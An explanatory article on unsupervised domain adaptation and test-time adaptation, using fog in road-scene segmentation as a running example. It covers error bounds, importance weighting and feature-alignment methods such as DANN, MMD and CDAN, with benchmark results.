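# Test-time adaptation and unsupervised domain adaptation

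## What is adaptation to unlabeled data, and when does it take place?

Adaptation to unlabeled data adjusts a trained machine-learning model to a new setting using inputs from that setting without their correct answers. The model first learns from labeled examples, which pair inputs with correct answers. Its accuracy often falls when conditions change, and new labels may be slow or expensive to get, while new inputs accumulate for free. Unsupervised domain adaptation retrains the model on the new inputs and the old labeled examples before deployment. Test-time adaptation updates the model while it is in use, on the same inputs for which it must make predictions.

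Road scenes are a good running example. A self-driving car needs to classify each pixel of a camera image as road, sidewalk, car, person or something else, a task called semantic segmentation. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, released 5,000 street images with fine pixel-by-pixel labels, which took more than an hour and a half per image to make and check. They deliberately left out heavy rain and snow because they thought such weather needed its own datasets. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, released such a dataset, with 4,006 images of Swiss roads in fog, rain, snow and darkness that took 3.3 hours each to label.

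HRNet, a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, scores 80.4% on Cityscapes and 38.4% on the foggy images of ACDC. The score is mean intersection-over-union, which divides each class's correctly labeled pixels by the sum of those pixels, the false alarms and the misses, then averages over 19 classes. Some of the drop may come from the different camera and country rather than the fog. Training on labeled foggy images can recover much of the loss. DeepLabv3+, another network, scores 45.7% in fog after training on clear weather and 68.7% after training on labeled fog. Sakaridis and colleagues also trained HRNet on both datasets at once and got 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, so one network can handle both kinds of weather. Adaptation methods try to close the gap using the foggy images without labels.

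### Domains and shifts

A domain is a joint probability distribution p(x, y) over inputs x and labels y. The source domain, p_S, is the distribution of the labeled training data. The target domain, p_T, is the distribution on which people use the model, and they have only unlabeled inputs from it. Without an assumption about how the two domains differ, the source labels give no information about the target labels. The two standard assumptions each hold one part of the joint distribution fixed.

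Under covariate shift the inputs change while the probability of each label given an input stays the same:

p_S(x) ≠ p_T(x), but p_S(y | x) = p_T(y | x).

The usual example is a model trained in clear weather and then used for driving in fog, where the classes are the same but look different. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), also uses this example.

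Under label shift the class proportions change while the inputs within each class keep their distribution:

p_S(y) ≠ p_T(y), but p_S(x | y) = p_T(x | y).

Suppose a diagnostic model learns from scans of equal numbers of healthy and ill patients, and a clinic then uses it in a region where the disease is common. Scans of ill patients look the same as they did in training, but they make up a larger share of the total.

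Fog fits the covariate-shift formula only loosely. Clear-weather data contain almost no images like the foggy ones, so the model has to extrapolate to label them. Unlabeled images also can't confirm that p(y | x) stays the same, as the formula assumes, because checking this requires the missing labels. Other shifts are even harder to handle with unlabeled data. Under concept shift, p(x) stays the same and p(y | x) changes, as when the same road-surface features are labeled "safe" in dry weather and "unsafe" in wet weather. Unlabeled inputs then give no evidence of the change. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) reviewed more than 400 papers and found that the large majority of test-time methods address covariate shift.

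### Who may use which data, and when

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) sorts the settings by the data each one needs and by its loss, the quantity that an update is meant to reduce. The table adds source-free and continual adaptation to this scheme. A loss written L(x_T) depends only on target inputs.

| Setting | Source data | Target data | Loss before use | Loss during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
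| Fine-tuning with labels | none | x_T, y_T | L(x_T, y_T) | none |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | x_S, y_S | x_T, collected in advance | L(x_S, y_S) + L(x_S, x_T) | none |
| Source-free adaptation | none | x_T, the whole set | L(x_T) | none |
| Test-time training | x_S, y_S | x_T, on arrival | L(x_S, y_S) + L(x_S) | L(x_T) |
| Fully test-time adaptation | none | x_T, on arrival | none | L(x_T) |
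| Continual test-time adaptation | none | x_T, a long changing stream | none | L(x_T), with no reset |

Every method in the table except test-time training can start from an already trained model. Fine-tuning requires labeled foggy images. Unsupervised domain adaptation needs unlabeled foggy images and the Cityscapes data at the same time, and it produces a fixed model. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) describes this setting as easier than handling unforeseen shifts, because most of the target distribution is known during training, but also more restrictive, because the model is useful only for the target its builders prepared for.

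Source-free adaptation suits a company that receives a trained network and a folder of foggy images but never the original training data. The company can go through the images many times before making a prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) counts source-free adaptation as a kind of test-time adaptation, whereas Xiao and Snoek use "test-time adaptation" only for methods that adapt along with prediction.

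Test-time training changes how the model is initially trained. The network has shared layers that feed two outputs, one for the main task and one for a self-supervised task, typically predicting how far an image has been rotated. The self-supervised task's labels come from the input itself. Training reduces both losses together. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) proposed using the self-supervised loss on each incoming image to update the network before it labels that image. An online version keeps the updates from one image to the next, on the assumption that the shift is constant or changes smoothly.

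Fully test-time adaptation leaves the original training alone and asks only for the model and the incoming data. Tent is the best-known method, and it updates the model to make its predictions more confident. By default it predicts first and updates afterward, so each batch of images affects only the batches that follow. Most methods that update weights share one rule:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − α ∇L(x_t; θ(t)).

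Here θ(t) denotes the model's weights at step t, x_t the current batch, α the step size, and ∇L the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In the continual setting, the weights start at those of the source model, θ(0), and are never reset, even when conditions change from fog to night to rain with no signal to mark the change, so mistaken updates can compound.

### Terms for the model and its predictions

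Batch normalization is a kind of network layer. A layer in an image network outputs many channels, each of which responds to some learned pattern. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, sped up training by rescaling every channel with its mean μ and variance σ², then applying a learned scale γ and a learned shift β:

y = γ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β,

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the division stable. With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, a value of 14 becomes 1 before γ and β act on it. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch. During use, the standard network switches to stored averages from the training data, so that its output for an image depends on that image alone. For the road model those averages describe clear weather. A method can recompute them from foggy batches instead, but then each prediction depends partly on which other images happen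 to share the batch.

Prediction entropy measures how spread out the predicted class probabilities are:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

with the sum running over the classes c. Take one pixel and three classes: road, sidewalk and terrain. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of about 0.39 with natural logarithms. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give about 1.09, close to the maximum for three classes, 1.10. The formula contains no true label. A confident mistake has the same low entropy as a confident correct answer.

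A pseudo-label is the model's own prediction, used as if it were the true label. In both examples it would be "road". Training on pseudo-labels is called self-training, and Liang and colleagues write its objective as the average over target inputs of

w(x) · d(ŷ, p(y | x; θ)),

where ŷ is the pseudo-label, d measures how far the prediction lies from it, and w(x) is a weight for that input. A common choice of d is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to ŷ. That comes to 0.11 for the confident pixel and 0.92 for the doubtful one, so without weights the shakier pseudo-label pulls harder on the model. Many methods therefore discard predictions below a confidence threshold, which amounts to setting w(x) to zero.

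The unadapted model is the source-trained model with its weights and stored statistics unchanged. It is the baseline for every comparison, and it is hard to beat. When Sakaridis and colleagues tested eight unsupervised domain adaptation methods with Cityscapes as the source and all of ACDC as the target, the unadapted model scored 38.0% and six of the eight methods scored lower. Most of these methods had done well on an easier test with computer-generated source images.

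### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence comes from artificially damaged photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions at 5 severities to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C does the same to 10,000 small test images in ten classes. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather such as fog, and digital damage such as heavy JPEG compression. An algorithm generates the fog by drawing new random clouds for every image.

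In the comparison that Maharana and colleagues compiled, an unadapted network misclassifies an average of 43.5% of CIFAR-10-C images at the highest corruption severity. Its error ranges from 9.3% for changes in brightness to 72.9% for impulse noise, with fog at 26.0%. On ImageNet-C, the unadapted error of ResNet-50, a standard image network, is 82.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich built these datasets to test finished models and asked researchers not to train on the corruptions. An adapting model does train on them, without labels, during testing. Its score therefore measures how well it performs after exposure to a corruption, rather than the robustness of a fixed model that has never seen one.

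Two other benchmarks vary the style of the images. *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017) introduced Office-Home, which has about 15,500 images of 65 kinds of everyday object in four domains: art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. Each ordered pair of domains is a separate task, for a total of 12. *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced DomainNet, which has about 0.6 million images in 345 categories and six domains, including sketches, infographics and quick doodles. Twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours removing images that did not belong.

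The running example, Cityscapes to ACDC, is also a benchmark. Researchers use it both for adaptation in advance and for continual streams in which fog, night, rain and snow follow one another, often for ten rounds. Unadapted baselines have improved a lot since 2021. Maharana and colleagues list 69.2% in fog for an unadapted SegFormer-B5, a newer network trained on Cityscapes. DeepLabv3+ reached about the same score with fog labels, although the two studies may not have scored the same images. A better starting model can help as much as adaptation, and a gain measured on an old network may not carry over to a new one.

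### Where the idea came from and why people want it

Statisticians studied covariate shift well before deep learning. Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 paper examined reweighting training examples to better represent the target inputs. Xiao and Snoek trace test-time adaptation to Vladimir Vapnik's advice not to solve a more general problem than the one at hand, and to transductive learning, which uses the test inputs in training. In the 2010s, researchers applied domain adaptation to deep networks, mostly using source and target data together. Work on adapting deep networks during use grew quickly around 2020, after test-time training and Tent, and continual test-time adaptation followed in 2022.

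One motive is limited access to the source data. A hospital may be free to share a trained model but not its patients' scans, and Wang and colleagues list privacy, bandwidth and profit as reasons a model may be distributed without its data. Another motive is the time needed for labeling. At 3.3 hours an image, labeling the 400 fog images in ACDC's training set takes about 1,300 hours. The second motive is weaker when the new condition is known in advance, because a small labeled set may be enough. The best of the eight methods tested on ACDC reached 45.7%, while the same kind of network trained on 100 labeled ACDC images reached 47.1%. Labeling 100 images takes about 330 hours, a modest amount of work for a car maker.

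The case for adapting during use is strongest for unforeseen conditions, such as a failing sensor or weather missing from every dataset, because the model has to keep making predictions before anyone can collect and label examples. The adaptation also has to be fast. A car at 60 miles an hour travels nearly 30 meters in a second, so a one-second update would come too late for the scene that prompted it.

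## When can unlabeled data from the new domain help at all?

Unlabeled inputs show where the target data lie but not which classes they belong to. Suppose the source domain has class A clustered around (−2, 0) and class B around (2, 0), and the target inputs form two clusters, around (0, −2) and (0, 2). A quarter turn counterclockwise would carry A to the bottom cluster and B to the top one, and a quarter turn clockwise would do the reverse. Both rotations fit the target data, however many unlabeled points there are. A classifier that is right about a target point under one labeling is wrong about it under the other, so its error rates under the two labelings add up to 100%. To do better than chance in both cases, an algorithm needs further information, such as the direction of the rotation.

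Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, measure this remaining doubt. They start from a probability distribution over possible source domains, target domains and labeling rules, discard the rules that conflict with the source labels, and compute the entropy of the target labels under the rules that remain. If both turns are equally likely, the entropy is one bit per point, and knowing the direction of the turn reduces it to zero. They prove that every learner's error has a lower bound that rises with this entropy. Practitioners rarely have such a distribution, and most of the theory deals with the worst case instead.

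### A bound on target error

The best-known worst-case guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to two-class problems and to any classifier h from a chosen family H, such as all straight-line boundaries:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ.

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target inputs that h gets wrong. The HΔH-divergence, d_HΔH, compares how often two classifiers disagree in each domain:

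d_HΔH = 2 · sup |Pr_S[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|,

where the supremum, in effect the maximum, runs over all pairs h, h′ in H. It lies between 0 and 2 and involves no labels. It is large when two classifiers that are nearly interchangeable on the source give different answers on the target. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can reach. Call that classifier h*.

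Suppose h is wrong on 5% of source inputs. The pair of classifiers whose disagreement rate changes most between domains disagrees on 2% of source inputs and 12% of target inputs, so half the divergence is 10%. The best shared classifier, h*, is wrong on 1% of source inputs and 3% of target inputs, so λ is 4%. The target error of h is then at most 5% + 10% + 4% = 19%.

The proof uses the triangle inequality: wherever h is wrong, either h disagrees with h* or h* is wrong too.

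1. On the target, the error of h is at most the error of h* (3%) plus the rate at which h and h* disagree.
2. That rate exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most half the divergence (10%), because both classifiers belong to H.
3. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which is at most 5 + 1 = 6% of inputs.

These add up to 3 + 10 + 6 = 19%.

With finite samples, the bound gains another term, 4√((2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′), where m′ is the number of unlabeled inputs from each domain, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible H is. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues tested their ideas on Amazon reviews, with at least 5,000 unlabeled reviews per product type and d = 1,601. With 5,000 reviews and δ = 0.05, the extra term is about 9.7, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take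 nearly 100 million reviews from each domain. The researchers therefore used the theory to predict which domains would transfer well rather than to estimate error rates.

### Estimating the divergence, and why λ is out of reach

A classifier trained to tell source inputs from target inputs, using equal numbers of each, can estimate the divergence. If the best such classifier is wrong on a fraction e of the inputs, the divergence is 2(1 − 2e). This is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing (e = 50%) and 2 when it separates the domains perfectly (e = 0). An error of 45% gives a divergence of 0.2, half of which is the 10% in the example above.

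The formula gives the exact HΔH-divergence only if the domain classifier can pick out any region where two members of H disagree. Finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable, even when H contains only linear classifiers. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues instead trained an ordinary linear classifier, which can only underestimate the divergence, but its estimates still correlated well with the loss from training on one product type and testing on another.

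A domain classifier could presumably separate foggy street images from clear ones almost perfectly. Half the divergence would then be close to 1, and the bound would not rule out any error rate. Adversarial alignment, covered in the next section, tries to reduce the divergence by training the network to produce features from which a domain classifier can't tell the domains apart. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that reducing the divergence may not be enough if no classifier does well on both domains.

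λ measures how well a single classifier can do on both domains, but computing it requires the target error of h*, and therefore target labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. They assumed λ was negligible for reviews because words of praise mean much the same for books and kitchenware. For road scenes, a good shared classifier seems to exist, since the network that Sakaridis and colleagues trained on both Cityscapes and ACDC did well on each, but they needed ACDC labels to find this out.

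### What no algorithm can guarantee

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that covariate shift plus a small λ is not enough for adaptation to succeed, and neither is covariate shift plus a small divergence. In both cases, for every learner that uses labeled source data and unlabeled target data, and for every sample size, some labeling of the target satisfies the assumptions and gives the learner an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

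The two-cluster example shows why a small λ is not enough. Whichever way the points turned, some diagonal line classifies both domains perfectly, so λ is 0. But the two candidate diagonals agree on all the source points and disagree on all the target points, so the divergence is at its maximum.

Unlabeled target data can fail to help even when the divergence is small and covariate shift holds. In one example, the source points lie at 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and so on up to 1, all with label 0. The target points lie at 0, 0.002, 0.004 and so on, all with label 1, and H contains only cutoffs on the line. Any interval holds nearly the same share of each domain, so the divergence is tiny. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both domains, so no point changes its label. Yet a cutoff that is right on the source is wrong on the target, and λ is close to 1. The learner would receive exactly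 the same data if the target points all had label 0.

The covariate shift assumption helps so little here because it constrains only the labels of inputs that appear in both domains. Two photographs are almost never identical pixel for pixel, so nearly any set of labels for the new domain satisfies the assumption unless similar images must also have similar labels.

The theorems concern worst cases, so an algorithm may still do well on the problems people actually meet, or by using an additional assumption. The bound above guarantees that if the divergence and λ are both small, a classifier's error on the target domain won't be much higher than its error on the source domain. But this guarantee already applies to a classifier trained on source data alone, so it gives a reason to trust the unadapted model without showing that adapting would improve it.

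In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) found settings where unlabeled target data provably help. In these settings, the learner needs only as many labeled source examples as ordinary learning requires, and unlabeled target inputs make up the rest of the sample. But even under strong assumptions, the total number of labeled and unlabeled examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

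### Importance weighting

Covariate shift is more useful when the domains overlap. Labeled source data can then stand in for target data if each example counts in proportion to

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x).

Let L(x) be the model's expected loss at input x, which is the same in both domains under covariate shift. Then Σ p_S(x) w(x) L(x) = Σ p_T(x) L(x), so the weighted source loss equals the target loss.

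Suppose 90 of 100 source images show clear weather and 10 show fog, while half of the target images show fog. Clear images get a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and foggy ones get 0.5/0.1 = 5. A classifier that is wrong on 5% of clear images and 40% of foggy ones has a source error of 8.5%. Its weighted error is 2.5 + 20 = 22.5%, which is its error on the target. The weights require no target labels and can come from a domain classifier trained on equal numbers of images from both domains. That classifier should give a foggy image a 5/6 chance of coming from the target, and 5/6 divided by 1/6 is 5.

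*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows when it helps to weight each training example by the ratio of its input's probability density in the target domain to its density in the source domain. For large samples, these weights are the best choice if the model is too simple to express the true relationship between inputs and outputs. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve should fit best where the target inputs lie. If the model can express the true relationship, equal weights are best because the same parameters are correct for all inputs and unequal weights only add noise.

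The noise can be severe. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², the 100 weighted images carry about as much information as 36 unweighted ones. If only one source image in 1,000 showed fog, 100,000 images would be equivalent to about 400. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) gives guarantees that hold if the average squared weight is finite, and points out simple cases where weighting fails. A common compromise is to pull the weights toward 1, which reduces the noise but corrects less of the shift. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best compromise depends on things the user doesn't know, including how severe the shift is.

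When the source has no foggy images, p_S(x) is zero for a foggy image, so the weight is undefined and there are no labeled foggy examples to count more heavily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a general impossibility: source data carry no information about labels in a region where the source has no inputs. Cityscapes has no heavy rain or snow, so this limit applies to some of ACDC.

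Weighting can also backfire when the covariate shift assumption fails, as in an example from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues. Source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their label is 1 below 0.7, 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 again above 0.9. All target inputs lie above 0.9, and the classifier must predict 1 below some cutoff and 0 above it. Unweighted training puts the cutoff at 0.7, which misclassifies 10% of the source and predicts 0 for every target input. Weighted training counts only the source inputs above 0.9, so it predicts 1 for every target input. The learner's data are the same whether the target labels are 1, as in the source, or 0, but weighting cuts the target error from 100% to zero in the first case and raises it from zero to 100% in the second.

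*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that importance weights affect deep networks early in training, but that the effect fades as training goes on. For most weight ratios tested, up to 256 to 1, the result eventually became indistinguishable from unweighted training. A likely reason is that a large network can fit every training example, so it no longer has to trade off errors on some examples against errors on others. L2 regularization, which penalizes large network weights, restored some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Importance weights can also help estimate target error when choosing among finished models, which a later section covers.

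### Newer theory

Recent work has tightened the bound without removing λ. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, replaces source error and divergence with a single quantity:

SMAE(h) = sup over f in H of (Pr_T[h(x) ≠ f(x)] − Pr_S[f(x) ≠ y]).

SMAE(h) is small only if h agrees on the target inputs with every classifier that does well on the source. Target error is at most SMAE(h) + λ, by the triangle inequality with f = h*. Every term in SMAE(h) can be measured without target labels. Stavropoulos also shows that a suitable training objective removes the source-error term from the older type of bound, leaving λ plus a discrepancy between the input distributions. In the earlier numerical example, if that discrepancy were again 10%, the bound would fall from 19% to 14%. In the two-cluster example, the 2010 bound allows 100% error. For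 a classifier that guesses at random, the new bound gives 50%, which is the classifier's actual error.

Other researchers let the learner decline to answer. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, note that all known ways of computing the divergence take exponential time, even for linear classifiers. One of their algorithms compares averages, squares and products of the input features across the two domains. It rejects the whole target sample if these differ too much, and otherwise returns a classifier whose error is at most a constant times λ, plus a small allowance. They prove that the error bound of any such algorithm must depend on λ.

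*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that rejects individual inputs, which would suit a car that meets a few strange scenes among many ordinary ones. If h* is wrong on 1% of the source and 3% of the target, no classifier has a source error below 1%, and the method may reject up to 20% of source inputs, then it accepts and misclassifies at most 3% + (1% + 1%)/0.2 = 13% of target inputs, plus a small allowance. These algorithms cover simple families, such as linear classifiers and short logical formulas, under well-behaved training distributions, and none yet has a guarantee for a network like HRNet.

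*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a bound on the added error that is intended for neural networks. The bound depends on how far the inputs have moved and on a computed cap on how sharply the model's loss can change. The paper has to assume covariate shift, because otherwise the bound would contain a term that unlabeled target data can't identify.

### The assumptions behind the methods

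*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) concludes that every adaptive classifier fails on some problem, because users have to assume its conditions hold. Four assumptions underlie most methods in use.

| Assumption | What must be true | Where methods use it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared classifier | One classifier does well on both domains, so λ is small | Making the domains' features alike | The same road surface is safe when dry and unsafe when wet |
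| Stable class-conditional inputs | Each class looks the same in both domains, perhaps after a transformation | Correcting for changed class proportions | The disease produces different symptoms in the new region |
| Clustered classes | Inputs of one class lie close together, with few inputs near the boundaries | Self-training and making predictions more confident | Fog blurs road and sidewalk into one cluster |
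| Small steps between domains | The model stays mostly right after each change | Adapting along a gradually changing stream | A car enters a dark tunnel |

Combining assumptions can determine labels that one assumption leaves ambiguous. In the two-cluster example, the clustering assumption implies that all points in a cluster share a label, but not which label. If the quarter turn happens in nine steps of 10 degrees, with unlabeled points at every step, each cluster's center moves about 0.35 units per step while the other cluster stays about 4 units away. A model that gives each new cluster the label of the nearest cluster from the previous step will then label both classes correctly throughout the turn. If the turn happens all at once, each new cluster is equally far from both old ones, so distance no longer determines its label.

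## Does making two domains look alike to the network make it accurate on both?

Alignment often makes a network more accurate on the target domain, but it doesn't guarantee this, and if the domains have different class proportions, perfect alignment makes errors unavoidable. The idea comes from the bound in the previous section, which adds source error, half the divergence between the domains, and λ, the combined error of the best shared classifier. If a classifier takes raw pixels as input, the divergence between foggy and clear photographs is fixed. But the last layer of a network takes features, the numbers that earlier layers compute from an image, and training can change those. Feature alignment trains the earlier layers to produce features from which a classifier can predict the source labels but not the domain. This lowers source error and divergence, but it can raise λ.

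### Domain-adversarial training

The best-known alignment method is the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, built it from three parts:

1. A feature extractor turns an image x into a list of features z.
2. A label classifier predicts the class from z. Its loss, L_y, is the average over source images of −log of the probability it gives to the correct class.
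3. A domain classifier predicts from z whether the image came from the source or the target. Its loss, L_d, has the same form, with the domain in place of the class. It needs no target labels, because the developers know which dataset each image came from.

The combined loss is

E = L_y − κ L_d,

where κ sets the weight of alignment. The feature extractor and the label classifier adjust their weights to lower E, while the domain classifier adjusts its own to lower L_d, which raises E. With step size α, one training step is

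θ_f ← θ_f − α (∂L_y/∂θ_f − κ ∂L_d/∂θ_f)
θ_y ← θ_y − α ∂L_y/∂θ_y
θ_d ← θ_d − α ∂L_d/∂θ_d

for the weights of the feature extractor, label classifier and domain classifier. The only unusual part is the minus sign before κ. Ordinary training would add the two gradients and so make the domains easier to tell apart.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) gets that minus sign simply, by putting a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −κ in the backward pass, so standard software can train all three parts at once.

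Suppose the domain classifier gives a foggy image a 90% chance of coming from the target, for a loss of 0.11. The classifier's update raises that probability, while the reversed gradient changes the features to lower it. If the features end up with no information about the domain, the classifier's best possible answer is 50% for every image, with a loss of 0.69. It is then wrong half the time, and the estimated divergence is zero.

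Ganin and colleagues filled half of each batch with source images and half with target images. They raised κ gradually from 0 to 1 because an untrained domain classifier gives noisy gradients. κ reached 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 after half. After training, only the feature extractor and label classifier are used.

A domain classifier that does no better than chance may simply be too weak. Ganin and colleagues note that the bound applies only if the domain classifier is at least as flexible as the label classifier. Even then, a network can reach a state where the domain classifier fails although the two feature distributions still differ.

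In their experiments, DANN raised accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 54.9% to 73.9% when the source was SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs. A network trained on MNIST labels reached 99.4%. With computer-generated numbers as the source and SVHN as the target, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, close to the 92.2% of a network trained on SVHN labels. With MNIST as the source and SVHN as the target, DANN did not improve on the unadapted model's accuracy of about 25%. DANN probably helped in only one direction between these two datasets because a network trained on the varied SVHN images already produces overlapping features for both, whereas one trained on MNIST separates them sharply.

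Smaller divergence between domains and higher accuracy don't always go together. On Amazon reviews, DANN's features had a lower estimated divergence than an ordinary network's, and DANN had higher accuracy. But marginalized stacked denoising autoencoders, which learn features by reconstructing deliberately damaged reviews, improve accuracy on new product types even though their features have a higher divergence than the raw data.

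### Matching distributions without a domain classifier

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares the domains with a fixed formula, so there is no second network to train. It uses a kernel k(a, b), a similarity score that is 1 for identical features and falls toward 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = E[k(z_S, z_S′)] + E[k(z_T, z_T′)] − 2 E[k(z_S, z_T)].

The terms are the average similarity within the source, within the target, and between them. Suppose half of the source inputs have a feature value of −1 and half have 1, while all target inputs have 0. The means are equal. With k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), the three averages are 0.57, 1 and 0.61, so MMD² is about 0.35, which reflects the difference in spread. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (2015) combined several kernels and applied MMD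 to the last three layers of an image network, which are the most specialized for the original task. It froze the first three layers and fine-tuned the two in between.

Correlation alignment, or CORAL, matches only covariances, which record how each pair of features varies together. *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) writes its loss as

L_CORAL = ‖C_S − C_T‖² / (4d²),

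where C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices, d is the number of features, and the double bars mean that one squares every entry of the difference and adds them up. If two features each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8 in clear weather but −0.8 in fog, the loss is (1.6² + 1.6²)/16 = 0.32. The original method transforms the source features linearly before training a classifier on them. *Deep CORAL* (2016) instead adds the loss to the training of a deep network. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that covariances may miss more complex structure. Two tight clusters at −1 and 1, for instance, have the same mean and variance as a single bell curve around 0.

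Optimal transport treats each domain as a pile of mass and looks for the cheapest way to move one onto the other. It chooses amounts γ_ij to send from source point i to target point j so that the total cost

Σ γ_ij c(x_i, x_j)

is as small as possible, every source point sends out all its mass, and every target point receives its full share. The cost c is typically the squared distance. Each source point then moves to the average position of the places that received its mass, taking its label along, and a classifier trains on the moved points. *Feature Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation using Optimal Transport* (2018) describes a common variant with an extra entropy term, which spreads each point's mass more evenly and makes the problem much faster to solve.

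According to *A Survey on Optimal Transport for Machine Learning* (2021), the method assumes that an unknown transformation of the inputs caused the shift, and that the right transformation is the one that moves the inputs least. In the two-cluster example from the previous section, this holds if the clusters rotate by 60 degrees. Each cluster ends up 2 units from its own old position and 3.5 units from the other's, so the plan with the least movement labels everything correctly. If they rotate by 120 degrees, the distances swap and every label is wrong.

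Unequal class proportions cause another problem. If half of the source patients are ill but only a tenth of the target patients are, a transport plan that moves all the mass has to send most of the ill source patients to healthy target patients. *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation* (2015) adds a penalty for sending source points with different labels to the same target point. This keeps the classes apart but doesn't determine which target group belongs to which class. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (2016) derives a bound on target error that still depends on both λ and the distance between the domains.

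### Using the classifier's predictions

DANN and MMD ignore classes, so they may align foggy roads with clear sidewalks. *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced CDAN to try to prevent this. CDAN's domain classifier receives every feature multiplied by every predicted class probability. With features (2, 1) and probabilities (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), it receives the six numbers 1.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. If the predictions are correct and confident, averaging these products over a domain gives each class's mean features multiplied by that class's share of the inputs. The domain classifier can therefore detect that roads look different in the two domains even when the average features over all classes match. Giving it the features and probabilities side by side, without multiplying them, did not work well in the paper's tests.

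A variant, CDAN+E, gives more weight to confident predictions. It weights each image by 1 + e^(−H), where H is the prediction entropy. The confident road pixel from the first section gets a weight of 1.68, and the doubtful one gets 1.34.

Saito, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, did without a domain classifier. They attached two label classifiers to one feature extractor and measured how much the two disagree about an input:

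d(p₁, p₂) = (1/K) Σ |p₁ₖ − p₂ₖ|,

where K is the number of classes. Training repeats three steps:

1. Train the feature extractor and both classifiers on source labels.
2. Freeze the feature extractor and train the classifiers to disagree as much as possible on target images while still labeling source images correctly.
3. Freeze the classifiers and train the feature extractor to reduce their disagreement on target images.

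Two classifiers that agree on the source images can disagree on a target image only if its features lie away from those of the source images or near a class boundary. Step 2 finds such images, and step 3 moves their features. This follows the bound closely, since the HΔH-divergence also measures how much the rate of disagreement between two classifiers can differ across the two domains.

### What alignment achieved on benchmarks

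The table gives accuracies from studies by Long and colleagues and by Saito and colleagues. VisDA has 12 classes, with about 152,000 computer-generated images as the source and 55,000 photographs as the target.

| Method | What it matches | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | nothing | 46.1% | 52.4% |
| MMD | features, with a kernel | 56.3% | 61.1% |
| DANN | features, with a domain classifier | 57.6% | 57.4% |
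| CDAN+E | features multiplied by predictions | 65.8% | 70.0% |
| Classifier discrepancy | two classifiers' predictions | – | 71.9% |

The Office-Home column and CDAN+E's VisDA score come from Long and colleagues, who used ResNet-50. Saito and colleagues used the larger ResNet-101 for the rest of the VisDA column, so the last two VisDA scores are not directly comparable.

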